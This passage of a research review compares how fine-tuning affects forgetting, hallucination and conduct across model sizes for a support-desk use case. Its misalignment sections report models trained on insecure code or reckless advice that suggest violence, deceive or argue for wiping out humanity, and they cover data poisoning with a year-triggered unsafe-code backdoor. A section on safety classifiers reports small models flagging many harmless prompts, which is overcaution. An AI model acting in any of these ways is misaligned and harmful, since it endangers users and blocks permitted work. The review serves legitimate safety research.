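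Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the new facts used a million realistic names, but by only about 4 points when they used a million random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels barely changed the result, so the damage came from the names in the questions.

Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate names by replacing one or two parts of each realistic name with random text. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

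| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The losses rise steadily with similarity. The explanation in the paper resembles the earlier account of overlapping features. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, by an amount proportional to the overlap between its representations of the two names. Over many new facts, these pushes accumulate:

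$$\text{typical disturbance} \propto \eta\sqrt{\frac{M\,\overline{\rho^2}}{d}}$$

Here η is the learning rate, M the number of new facts, $\overline{\rho^2}$ the average squared overlap between new names and the old one, and d the width of the model's representations. The model forgets a fact when the disturbance lifts a wrong answer above the right one, so facts whose right answer has a narrow lead are most at risk. In the 1.5B model, accuracy did fall further on "maybe known" facts than on highly known ones, by 21 points compared with 13.

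The formula implies that wider models forget less. For the support desk's two Llama models, the advantage would be about as small as in the earlier network-width calculation, if the overlap and learning rate were the same. This estimate is rough because Kaplan and colleagues derived the formula for a simplified memory and claim only that it predicts which conditions cause more forgetting.

These results are consistent with the finding that a 6M model can run out of capacity. Storing which of about 200 countries a place is in takes roughly 8 bits, so a million such facts need about 8 million bits. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a 1.5B model can hold 3 to 6 billion bits, so the experiment used less than 0.3 percent of its capacity. Marek and colleagues, by contrast, taught a second language to a 6M model that was already nearly full. The 1.5B model also learned thousands of facts under a similar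 penalty for forgetting and lost very little, which the 6M model couldn't do.

However, the experiment can't completely rule out a capacity effect, because it tested only facts that the model knew very well. A model with too little capacity might lose rarer information first.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a 44M model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the model lost much of what it knew about the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. Replaying old biographies helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network with no attention layers behaved the same way. These results also point to the feed-forward layers as the source of the loss. In PaLM 2-S the harm came late rather than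 early, but the models and data are too different to attribute the contrast to size.

The mix of known and unknown facts in the training data also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on four types of fact about invented people, such as their university and year of birth. When all the training facts of one type were unknown, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few unknown facts did a great deal of harm when the data included no known facts of the same type, but they did little harm when it did.

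Dang and colleagues found that training on unknown facts made the model pay less attention to the person's name and rely more on the surrounding words. The errors also spread to questions with similar wording, even when their meanings differed. Adding a few known facts late in training restored attention to the name and prevented many of the errors. A support desk could try adding questions late in training that resemble its tickets and that the model already answers correctly.

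### Learning to guess from a larger model

Companies often train small models on answers written by larger ones, which know more. If the small model doesn't know the fact in an answer, the example may teach it to give plausible answers whether or not it knows the facts. Researchers call this knowledge mismatch. In the opposite mismatch, training a model to say "I don't know" about something it does know teaches it to withhold answers.

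Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this with the original LLaMA models. They asked the 7B and 13B models trivia questions. For each model, they made a set of training labels, using the correct answer for questions the model got right and "I don't know" for the rest. They then fine-tuned the 7B model separately on each set of labels and tested both versions on 17,524 new questions.

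After five passes, the model trained on its own labels gave 426 wrong answers and 6,614 right ones. When trained on the 13B model's labels, it gave 1,134 wrong answers and 7,475 right ones, so the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 6 to 13 percent. But it also attempted 1,569 more questions and got 55 percent of them right.

Which version is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Training on the 13B labels added 861 right answers and 708 wrong ones, so it is worse only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A support desk where a wrong answer could promise a customer a refund would probably prefer the model that was trained on labels it produced itself.

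The results varied a lot with the length of training, as these figures calculated from the published counts show.

| Passes | Attempts wrong, own labels | Attempts wrong, 13B labels | Extra answers with 13B labels | Share of extra answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 1,678 | 71% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 16.4% | 1,359 | 65% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 16.3% | 888 | 15% |
| 4 | 8.4% | 21.4% | 2,378 | 37% |
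| 5 | 6.1% | 13.2% | 1,569 | 55% |

The 13B labels gave a higher error rate every time, but the exact figures for any one row shouldn't carry much weight. One confounder is that the 13B model knew more answers, so its labels included fewer examples of "I don't know". The 7B model may have guessed more simply because it saw fewer of those examples.

A newer experiment avoids that problem. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers to general requests. Every version of the data had 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, and the versions differed only in what share of the facts in those answers the model already knew. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from their other figures.

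| Training facts already known | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 39.1% |

Training only on known facts cut the number of unsupported claims by more than half, even though the number of refusals in the data stayed the same. This is good evidence for knowledge mismatch. But the model also made fewer correct claims and refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. The share of supported claims was about the same at 50 and 0 percent, so removing only some of the unknown facts may not help much. Becker and colleagues also couldn't hold the number of claims in the answers equal across the three datasets.

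Training a small model on its own answers is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. When Becker and colleagues did this without checking the answers, 34 percent of the claims in biographies were supported, compared with 36 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The model's answers contained false statements, which the training may have reinforced. Wee and Baghdadi had avoided this by replacing wrong answers with "I don't know".

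A more careful filtering method worked better. For each claim in a training answer, Becker and colleagues generated five questions and had the model answer each one twice. They kept the claim only if the model's answers agreed with it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. After the model was trained on the filtered data, 56 percent of the claims in its biographies were supported. It also became overcautious, refusing 30 of 541 unrelated requests, most of them for creative writing. The same method raised the share of supported claims for OLMo 3 7B from 37 to 47 percent. Becker and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes within a family.

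Learning from a larger model doesn't always increase hallucination. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) describes models from 350M to 8B parameters trained to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of a single fixed answer. These probabilities also show how uncertain the larger model is. The paper reports that this mostly gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning, although one of four small models got slightly worse at summarising news. The tests of small models scored answers by their similarity to reference texts, which only indirectly measures how many false statements the answers contain.

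### Do larger models make fewer errors?

Kaplan and colleagues also ran their main experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. After training on known and unknown facts, both models got 85 to 86 percent of held-out known facts right, 11 to 12 points lower than after training on known facts alone. The 1.5B model dropped by about 18 points. On "maybe known" facts, the larger models dropped by 18 to 19 points and the 1.5B model by 21.

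This suggests that larger models are somewhat more robust, but the evidence is limited. In another plot, the 1.5B model's final accuracy is about 80 percent rather than 78, which would reduce its gap to about 15 points. The paper also reports only one learning rate, and the best rate may differ between model sizes.

The training method made more difference than model size. With self-distillation, the 1.5B model kept about 91 percent of the facts it could reliably recall before fine-tuning, a higher share than either larger model kept with ordinary fine-tuning. The larger models probably still answered more questions correctly overall, because they could recall more facts to begin with.

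Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) compare model sizes more cleanly in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, but without fine-tuning on new facts. They trained models of 3M to 1.6B parameters from scratch on facts in a fixed format, such as a person, the phrase "date of birth" and the date. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the correct answers in the training data. This measures how often a model gets facts from its training data wrong.

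Larger models made fewer of these errors on the same dataset. But the largest model still got about 5 percent of its training facts wrong after many passes through the smallest dataset, which had about 6.5 million facts. Taking the most probable answer instead of sampling cut this to about 1.5 percent. Larger datasets led to more errors at every model size, since each model had more to memorise. On facts outside the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time.

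Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to flag wrong answers and found that larger models' errors were harder to detect. This is partly because the errors were rarer. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 4 percent of right ones. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 answers wrong, the detector flags 420 answers, and 95 percent of those flags are correct. If the model gets only 50 wrong, the detector flags 78 answers, and about half of those flags are mistaken. The detector is equally good in both cases, but it would score lower in the second on the measure that Hron and colleagues used. They acknowledge that the different error rates strongly affected their results. Someone checking a larger model's answers would still waste more time on false alarms for each error found.

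*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models did worse on another kind of error, in which a common fact displaces a rare one. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea might name Kim Jong Un, because the name's strong association with the country outweighs the word "singer".

Suppose that 1,900 of the support desk's tickets mention a 30-day refund period, while 100 tickets about sale goods mention 14 days. After fine-tuning, the model might promise 30 days to a customer who bought something in a sale. The study measures this with a ratio:

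$$R = \frac{P(\text{common answer, when asked about the rare case})}{P(\text{common answer, when asked about the common case})}$$

If the model outputs "30 days" for 90 percent of ordinary customers and 45 percent of sale customers, R is 0.5. In models that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch on artificial data, R rose by a constant amount each time model size doubled. It also rose with the ratio of common to rare examples and with the amount of wording the two cases shared.

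The researchers then fine-tuned released models of 160M to 13B parameters on invented facts. The formulas from the first experiment predicted R with an average error of 8 percent. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at finding general patterns and therefore more likely to ignore exceptions. The released models came from several families, so they differed in more than size.

A higher R doesn't mean a larger model makes more mistakes overall. A small model that has learned neither refund period might answer "7 days" or "60 days". Those answers are wrong but don't count towards R, because they aren't the common answer. The three studies therefore measure different things.

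| Study | Sizes | Error measured | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.5B, 7B and 8B | Wrong answers, after fine-tuning, about facts the model knew before | Somewhat fewer errors |
| Hron and colleagues | 3M to 1.6B | Wrong answers about facts in the training data, without fine-tuning on new facts | Fewer errors, but harder to detect |
| Zhang and colleagues, on overshadowing | 160M to 13B | Common answers given in place of rare ones, including after fine-tuning | More errors |

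Fine-tuning can also reduce fabrication in a specific task. In code completion, *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports an improvement of 18.8 points for a 7B model and 12.8 points for a 3B model.

The support desk could reduce overshadowing at any model size by adding more tickets about sale goods, since R depends on how heavily the common cases outnumber the rare ones. Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that needs no further training. It compares the model's predictions with and without the neglected words, then favours the tokens that those words make more likely. On a test that asks for well-known proverbs with a changed ending, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 28.8 to 41.9 percent.

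## Narrow training data and changes in conduct: a case where larger models may do worse

Fine-tuning on a small, flawed dataset can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In the widest comparison so far, training on insecure code did this reliably only in models above 200B parameters, although larger models are usually said to be more robust to fine-tuning. Among smaller models, the kind of training data matters much more than size, and the evidence for any trend with size is weak and contradictory.

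### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. A version trained on secure code did not do this. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

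Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Their results for GPT-4o show why the version trained on secure code matters. Higher scores are better on all four tests.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct in sentence completions | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Deception test | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
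| Truthfulness | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Harmful requests refused | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

Training on secure code lowered the conduct score by 1.4 points, the kind of side effect any fine-tuning can have. Training on insecure code lowered it by a further 13.4 points. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests, so it had learned something from the insecure code and applied it elsewhere, rather than simply losing its safety training.

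### Two of twelve open-weight models

Schreiber and Goldstein then tested 12 open-weight models of 4B to 671B parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on insecure and secure code, with two seeds for each, using LoRA at rank 32 and a single pass over 5,400 examples. They gave every fine-tuned model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10. After training on secure code, one model completed that sentence with "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, the same model described threatening the person with a gun.

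The measure of emergent misalignment is the average score after fine-tuning on secure code minus the average score after fine-tuning on insecure code. These are the results for nine of the 12 models.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Seeds with significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1 |
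| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect with both seeds. Across these models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67. The rank correlation was nearly the same, so DeepSeek's very large size does not fully explain the correlation.

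The trend still depends on very few models. Among the nine open-weight models of 120B or less, the correlation calculated from the published gaps is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's size, 200B, is an outside estimate. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, and their listed sizes would be much smaller if Schreiber and Goldstein had counted only active parameters.

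The 8B Llama, the larger of the support-desk company's two candidates, showed no significant misalignment with either seed. But with one seed, the insecure version was significantly less truthful than the secure one.

### Do well-behaved models have further to fall?

Models that started with higher conduct scores had larger drops in those scores after fine-tuning on insecure code. The correlation was −0.60 and remained after adjusting for model size. Schreiber and Goldstein describe initial alignment as a second predictor of the drop, separate from size.

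However, initial alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure and secure versions (correlation −0.15). Well-behaved models thus seem to lose more from fine-tuning in general, but do not seem especially prone to emergent misalignment. Part of the reason may be that, as with benchmark scores, a model that starts with a high score can drop further.

### A benchmark with no trend in size

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models of 4B to 70B on each of 13 flawed datasets, including insecure code and bad medical, legal and financial advice. They tested eight kinds of bad behavior, among them deception, discrimination, hallucination and help with dangerous requests, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model showed a behavior in a share r of its answers before training and r′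 after, they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now shows the behavior in every answer. The table gives averages over all behaviors and datasets. It also shows changes in the share of answers that made sense and in the average score on three capability tests.

| Model | Increase in bad behavior (Δ) | Coherent answers (points) | Capability (points) |
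|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |

The increase in bad behavior has no clear relation to size. The Gemma 3 4B and 12B models were practically tied, and Qwen3 8B did slightly worse than Qwen3 32B. Versions trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the flawed answers caused the increase.

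The result for Qwen3.8 27B may come from the training method. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, and LoRA could not reach the equivalent part of the other 48. Domingues and colleagues also used one seed per combination, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

An earlier study by Dickson, *The Devil in the Details* (2025), points to the opposite trend from Schreiber and Goldstein's. Among models from 1B to 32B, the larger ones were less affected, with a correlation of magnitude 0.63. That result was not statistically significant, and Schreiber and Goldstein calculate that the study had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect. They suggest that misalignment was too rare at these sizes for the study to reveal a threshold above 200B.

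### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in training data. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct showed no misalignment after training on insecure code in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, but had the second-largest increase in the benchmark, which averages over 13 datasets. The two studies mostly agree on insecure code alone. In the benchmark, models trained on it gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions Betley and colleagues used to demonstrate the effect.

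Schreiber and Goldstein also trained their 12 open-weight models on reckless medical advice. This time all of them became misaligned, including the 4B model, so small models can be affected too. The effect still grew with model size (correlation 0.90). However, medical advice is a less strict test of whether misalignment spreads beyond the training topic, because many of the unfinished sentences were also about harm and safety.

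Even data that looks acceptable can cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some.

The results also depend on the choice of test. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, which they picked because the answers were interesting, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. In the benchmark, training on insecure code increased discrimination by 0.18 even though it had no effect on the eight questions. The formula for Δ can also affect how models compare. Gemma 4 31B was deceptive in 70 percent of answers before training and rose by 12 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B started at 46 percent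 and rose by 24. Both get a Δ of about 0.4 because Gemma had less room to get worse.

LoRA rank probably doesn't explain this conflict, since both teams used rank 32 and α = 64. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with rank 1 adapters. But an adapter's strength also depends on how its output is scaled. Domingues and colleagues multiplied the output by α/√r, which is 11.3 at these settings, while the ordinary formula, α/r, gives 2. They also used one learning rate for every model, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein set it separately for each. Earlier experiments on forgetting show how much that choice can affect a comparison between model sizes.

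Loss of coherence can hide an effect of size. The benchmark leaves out answers that make no sense, and models trained on insecure code often give such answers, which is one reason researchers later built other datasets. Suppose a small and a large model each give 100 answers. The small model gives 30 nonsensical answers and 14 harmful ones, and the large model gives 10 nonsensical answers and 18 harmful ones. Both have a misalignment rate of 20 percent of coherent answers, even though the large model gave more harmful answers. In the benchmark, the four models up to 14B lost 14 to 27 points of coherence, and the four larger ones lost at most 13. By this measure of coherence, the larger models were more robust, although two of them were also the newest.

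One conflict remains even when the models are the same. Chua and colleagues, whose 2025 results Schreiber and Goldstein cite, found that after training on bad medical advice, Qwen3 32B had a misalignment rate of about 42 percent, compared with at most 9 percent for Qwen3 8B. The benchmark has the 8B slightly ahead of the 32B. It averages over many datasets and switches off the models' step-by-step reasoning, while Chua and colleagues studied reasoning models. Either difference could affect the results.

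### Learning too much from a flaw

A model that forgets little can still change its conduct for the worse. Suppose that 100 of the support desk's 2,000 tickets come from an employee who invented excuses to avoid paying refunds. The model might learn only to give bad answers about refunds, or it might learn that misleading people is acceptable and apply that to questions about medicine or money. A model that is better at finding general patterns could be more likely to learn the broader lesson, while keeping more of its earlier knowledge.

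Some evidence suggests that larger models learn more from a few bad examples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5B to 72B parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2 percent were harmful. One dataset mixed ordinary passages from books with a few helpful answers to harmful requests. After five passes through the data, larger models gave more harmful help on new requests. If the fit uses natural logarithms, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models also picked up more political bias from slanted news commentary. A third experiment, which taught models to write unsafe code only in a certain year, found a similar trend with size, but it was not statistically significant.

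Larger models were generally more affected, but in the Gemma 2 family they were less affected, possibly because the 2B version was unusually vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate for every size, which could explain part of the general trend. They also could not tell whether larger models learn more from any kind of example or whether their safety training is easier to remove. They tested only the behavior that the bad examples taught, so their results show that larger models generally learn a flaw faster, but not whether the flaw spreads to unrelated subjects.

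Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained a small model on artificial sequences to study how changes from narrow training spread. Each task had two valid answers, such as the last item in a sequence or the first. They trained the model to give one kind of answer everywhere, then retrained it to give the other kind on one task in one setting. The better the model had learned a task beforehand, the more the switch carried over to other settings. If larger models learn most tasks better, a flaw trained into them on one task should spread further. But the experiment covered only six tasks and one model size, so it does not test that prediction directly.

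Askin and colleagues found that, in real language models of 7B to 14B parameters, misalignment spreads more readily to the same kind of task on a new topic than to a new kind of task on the same topic. For example, a model trained on harmful medical advice was more likely to give harmful financial advice than to write a harmful summary of a medical text. A flaw in the support desk's replies would therefore be most likely to appear when the model is asked for advice on other topics.

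Loss of refusals seems to follow a different pattern. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), a fine-tuned 8B Llama gave critically harmful answers to dangerous requests 41 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for a larger Llama. Such results vary a good deal with the seed. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned three times on the same harmless instructions and complied with 34, 47 and 59 percent of harmful requests. Still, a smaller model could plausibly lose more of its refusals, while a larger one generalizes more broadly from a flaw in the data.

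### Stopping before the flaw spreads

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before their conduct got worse elsewhere. They saved copies of the model throughout each run and looked for the last one that did not behave significantly worse than its secure counterpart. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, that copy had on average learned 93 percent of the coding skill the model had at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent with one seed and all of it with the other after 8 of 40 steps. The lowest figure was 75 percent, in a run of Qwen3-235B.

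Early stopping worked much less well with medical advice. On average, the last safe copy of a model had achieved only 39 percent of the eventual improvement in training loss, and none had reached 90 percent. Improvement in loss is not the same as mastery of a skill, because a model can master a skill while its loss on the training text continues to fall. But the reckless advice was also closer to the conduct being tested, so it was harder to learn one without the other.

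Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit in models trained on several kinds of flawed data. Misalignment mostly increased as training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules when training a 32B Qwen model on risky financial advice, but none clearly gave better conduct at the same loss. Stopping early may therefore prevent misalignment mainly by keeping the model from fully learning its training data.

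Early stopping may also leave some misalignment in place. When a system prompt told the early-stopped Qwen3-235B to be malicious or evil, it gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52 to 53 percent and well above the secure version's 21 to 27 percent. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed much closer to its secure version when told to be evil.

Askin and colleagues found that further training on correct answers from almost any single topic and kind of task reduced misalignment to nearly zero, even when those answers differed from the data that had caused it. A company that discovers misalignment after fine-tuning could try this without first working out exactly which tickets caused it. It would still need to test the model on open-ended questions unrelated to its tickets, because a misaligned model could still score well on drafting replies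 and have a high refusal rate.

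## Small models adapted to one task: accuracy, fabrication and the choice of size

A small model fine-tuned for one narrow task often does it better than a much larger model that is only prompted. Fine-tuned models with 1B to 4B parameters usually score within a few points of fine-tuned models with 7B or 8B. But most of this evidence comes from test questions that resemble the training data. Small fine-tuned models can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs, and extra size seems to help more on these than on familiar ones. A company that tests only on held-out examples of its own data may therefore choose the wrong model.

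### Where small fine-tuned models win

Relation extraction means finding how the people, places and organisations in a text are connected, such as which company a person works for. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned five models of 360M to 3B parameters to do this. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of the text's relations that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On general text, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 0.83, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

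The two large models got a short instruction and no examples, while the small ones had learned the labelling conventions from training data. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier also beat both large models, so the advantage came from the training data rather than anything specific to small generative models.

Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned image-reading models to extract the payee, amount, date and bank from synthetic cheques. After training on about 3,000 cheques, the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL got all four fields right on 88.4 percent of test cheques and the 7B version on 88.9 percent. GPT-4.1, the best commercial system on this measure, scored 45.4 percent. The commercial systems lost most of their points on dates, often because they returned every date on the cheque instead of the one required. Five changes to GPT-4.1's prompt raised its date accuracy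 only from about 79 to 81 percent.

Other tasks show a similar pattern. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models of 110M to 8B parameters classified political events better than much larger commercial models. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), a 350M model beat larger ones at choosing and using software tools, on the benchmark its training targeted. Developers have since released stronger general models than any in these comparisons, so the margins may now be smaller. Small models also have a large advantage in cost and speed. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers have one-tenth to one-hundredth the cost and delay of prompted large models.

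Model size matters less once all the models have had the same training. A Mastercard study, *How Small Can You Go?* (not the database-query paper of the same name), fine-tuned models on 6,125 card-transaction descriptions. Each model had to split a short, messy description into ten fields, such as merchant name, street and postcode.

| Model | F1 (%) | Records with every field right | Records per second |
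|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 87.35 | 73.1% | 4.09 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 94.75 | 87.6% | 1.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 95.18 | 89.6% | 1.27 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 96.60 | 91.7% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.75 | 91.5% | 0.50 |

The 0.8B model is only two F1 points behind the 8B and runs nearly four times as fast. But a company that needs whole records to be correct would find errors in about 12 percent of them with the 0.8B and 8.5 percent with the 8B, almost a third fewer. The 4B and 8B are effectively tied. The researchers used the test data to pick the best saved copy of each model, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. They did not test the models on any other kind of text.

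### What happens outside the training range

Patel and colleagues also tried their cheque readers on 400 Indian cheques, which came from different banks and had a different layout and date format. The 3B model's F1 fell from 0.983 to 0.593. It gave the same date, 06/05/2024, for all 400 cheques, because every cheque in its training data came from 2024. A 2.2B model from another family, SmolVLM2, had scored lower than the 3B model on familiar cheques (0.906) but scored higher on the Indian ones (0.788). Two smaller models in the SmolVLM family, of 256M and 500M parameters, scored almost zero. The researchers did not test the 7B model on these cheques.

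So the larger of the two mid-sized models was more fragile, though the two also differed in family and training method. The 2.2B model was not a safe choice in general either. When Patel and colleagues trained the same models on insurance forms, the 2.2B model got only 29 percent of fields right, while a 500M model got 90 percent.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* compares fine-tuned 400M models with a prompted 8B model, Ministral 3, at judging whether a user's prompt is safe. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts. The ranges cover different training methods for the 400M models and different ways of prompting the 8B model.

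| Test | Fine-tuned 400M models | Prompted 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on prompts like the training data | 78.0 to 84.6% | 76.8 to 78.9% |
| Accuracy on real chat traffic | 75.4 to 86.3% | 78.3 to 84.0% |
| Accuracy on prompts that include disguised harmful requests | 54.5 to 69.6% | 73.2 to 77.9% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged as unsafe | 27.1 to 66.0% | 2.0 to 2.6% |

The small models looked at least as good as the 8B model on familiar prompts, but they flagged at least ten times as many harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Moving the cut-off between safe and unsafe would not fix this. On unfamiliar prompts, the small models with a classification layer were also worse than the 8B at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones.

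Training one 400M model with LoRA to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict improved its results. Its accuracy on the set with disguised requests rose from 55.7 to 69.0 percent, and its false alarm rate fell from 66 to 29 percent.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen models of 135M to 14B parameters to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The losses of the eight most comparable models differed by at most 0.028 nats for new participants in familiar experiments, but by up to 0.244 nats on eighteen new experiments, where the largest model in each family did best. A tenfold increase in size lowered Qwen3's loss by 0.014 nats on familiar experiments and 0.104 nats on new ones.

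Fine-tuning also helped much less on the new experiments. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat an untuned Qwen3 14B on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on new ones. So a company whose inputs vary a lot might do better with a larger, untuned model. For this comparison, Oh and Gobet used the same learning rate for every model size, which may have affected the results.

Fine-tuned small models do not always lose their advantage on unfamiliar inputs. In *Agents-K1* (2026), a 4B model trained to find names in text beat an untuned 32B model by 2.2 F1 points on familiar kinds of text and roughly tied with it on new kinds. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models also got better at choosing tools on outside benchmarks. The variety of the training data may explain some of the difference in results. For example,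 a model trained only on cheques from 2024 can learn to output that year without reading it from the cheque.

### Code completion: fewer invented names, shorter answers

Code editors use small models to fill gaps as a programmer types, and these models sometimes call functions or import packages that do not exist. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* describes training models to avoid this on 100,000 gaps in real code, with the original code as the right answer. On a test of gaps where models tend to invent names, exact matches rose from 45.9 to 58.7 percent for a 3B model and from 42.9 to 61.7 percent for a 7B model. The trained 3B model beat the untrained 7B model by almost 16 points.

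Part of the gain came from learning when to stop. The untrained models often wrote the right line and then kept writing, which counted as a failure. When the researchers cut every answer to the correct number of lines, the gain fell to 7.2 points for the 3B model and 13.0 for the 7B.

The 3B model also lost some general skill. On gaps that needed several lines of code, its score fell from 27.1 to 11.0 percent, while the 7B model's rose from 16.1 to 22.9. Nearly all the training answers were one line long, and the 3B seems to have learned to keep every answer short. The paper attributes this to the 3B's limited capacity and recommends the method only for models of 7B or more.

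Other results in the paper make capacity a less convincing explanation. A 7B model trained only on import lines, which are especially short, scored 0.8 percent on the multi-line gaps. A 3B model trained only on function names scored 21.2 percent, far above the 3B model trained on the full mix. StarCoder2-7B, trained on the full mix, fell from 24.6 to 18.6 percent. The choice of examples therefore mattered at least as much as size. The multi-line test also has only 118 questions, so the 3B model trained on the full mix dropped from 32 right answers to 13.

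The larger model also needed more data. With 20,000 training examples, the 7B model scored 26.9 percent on the invented-name test, well below its score before training, while the 3B model's score rose to 53.2 percent. The paper does not repeat these runs with other seeds, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even so, if a company has only 2,000 tickets, the larger model may not learn from them more reliably. The company should also include some long replies in the training data if it needs the model to write them.

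### New names and facts

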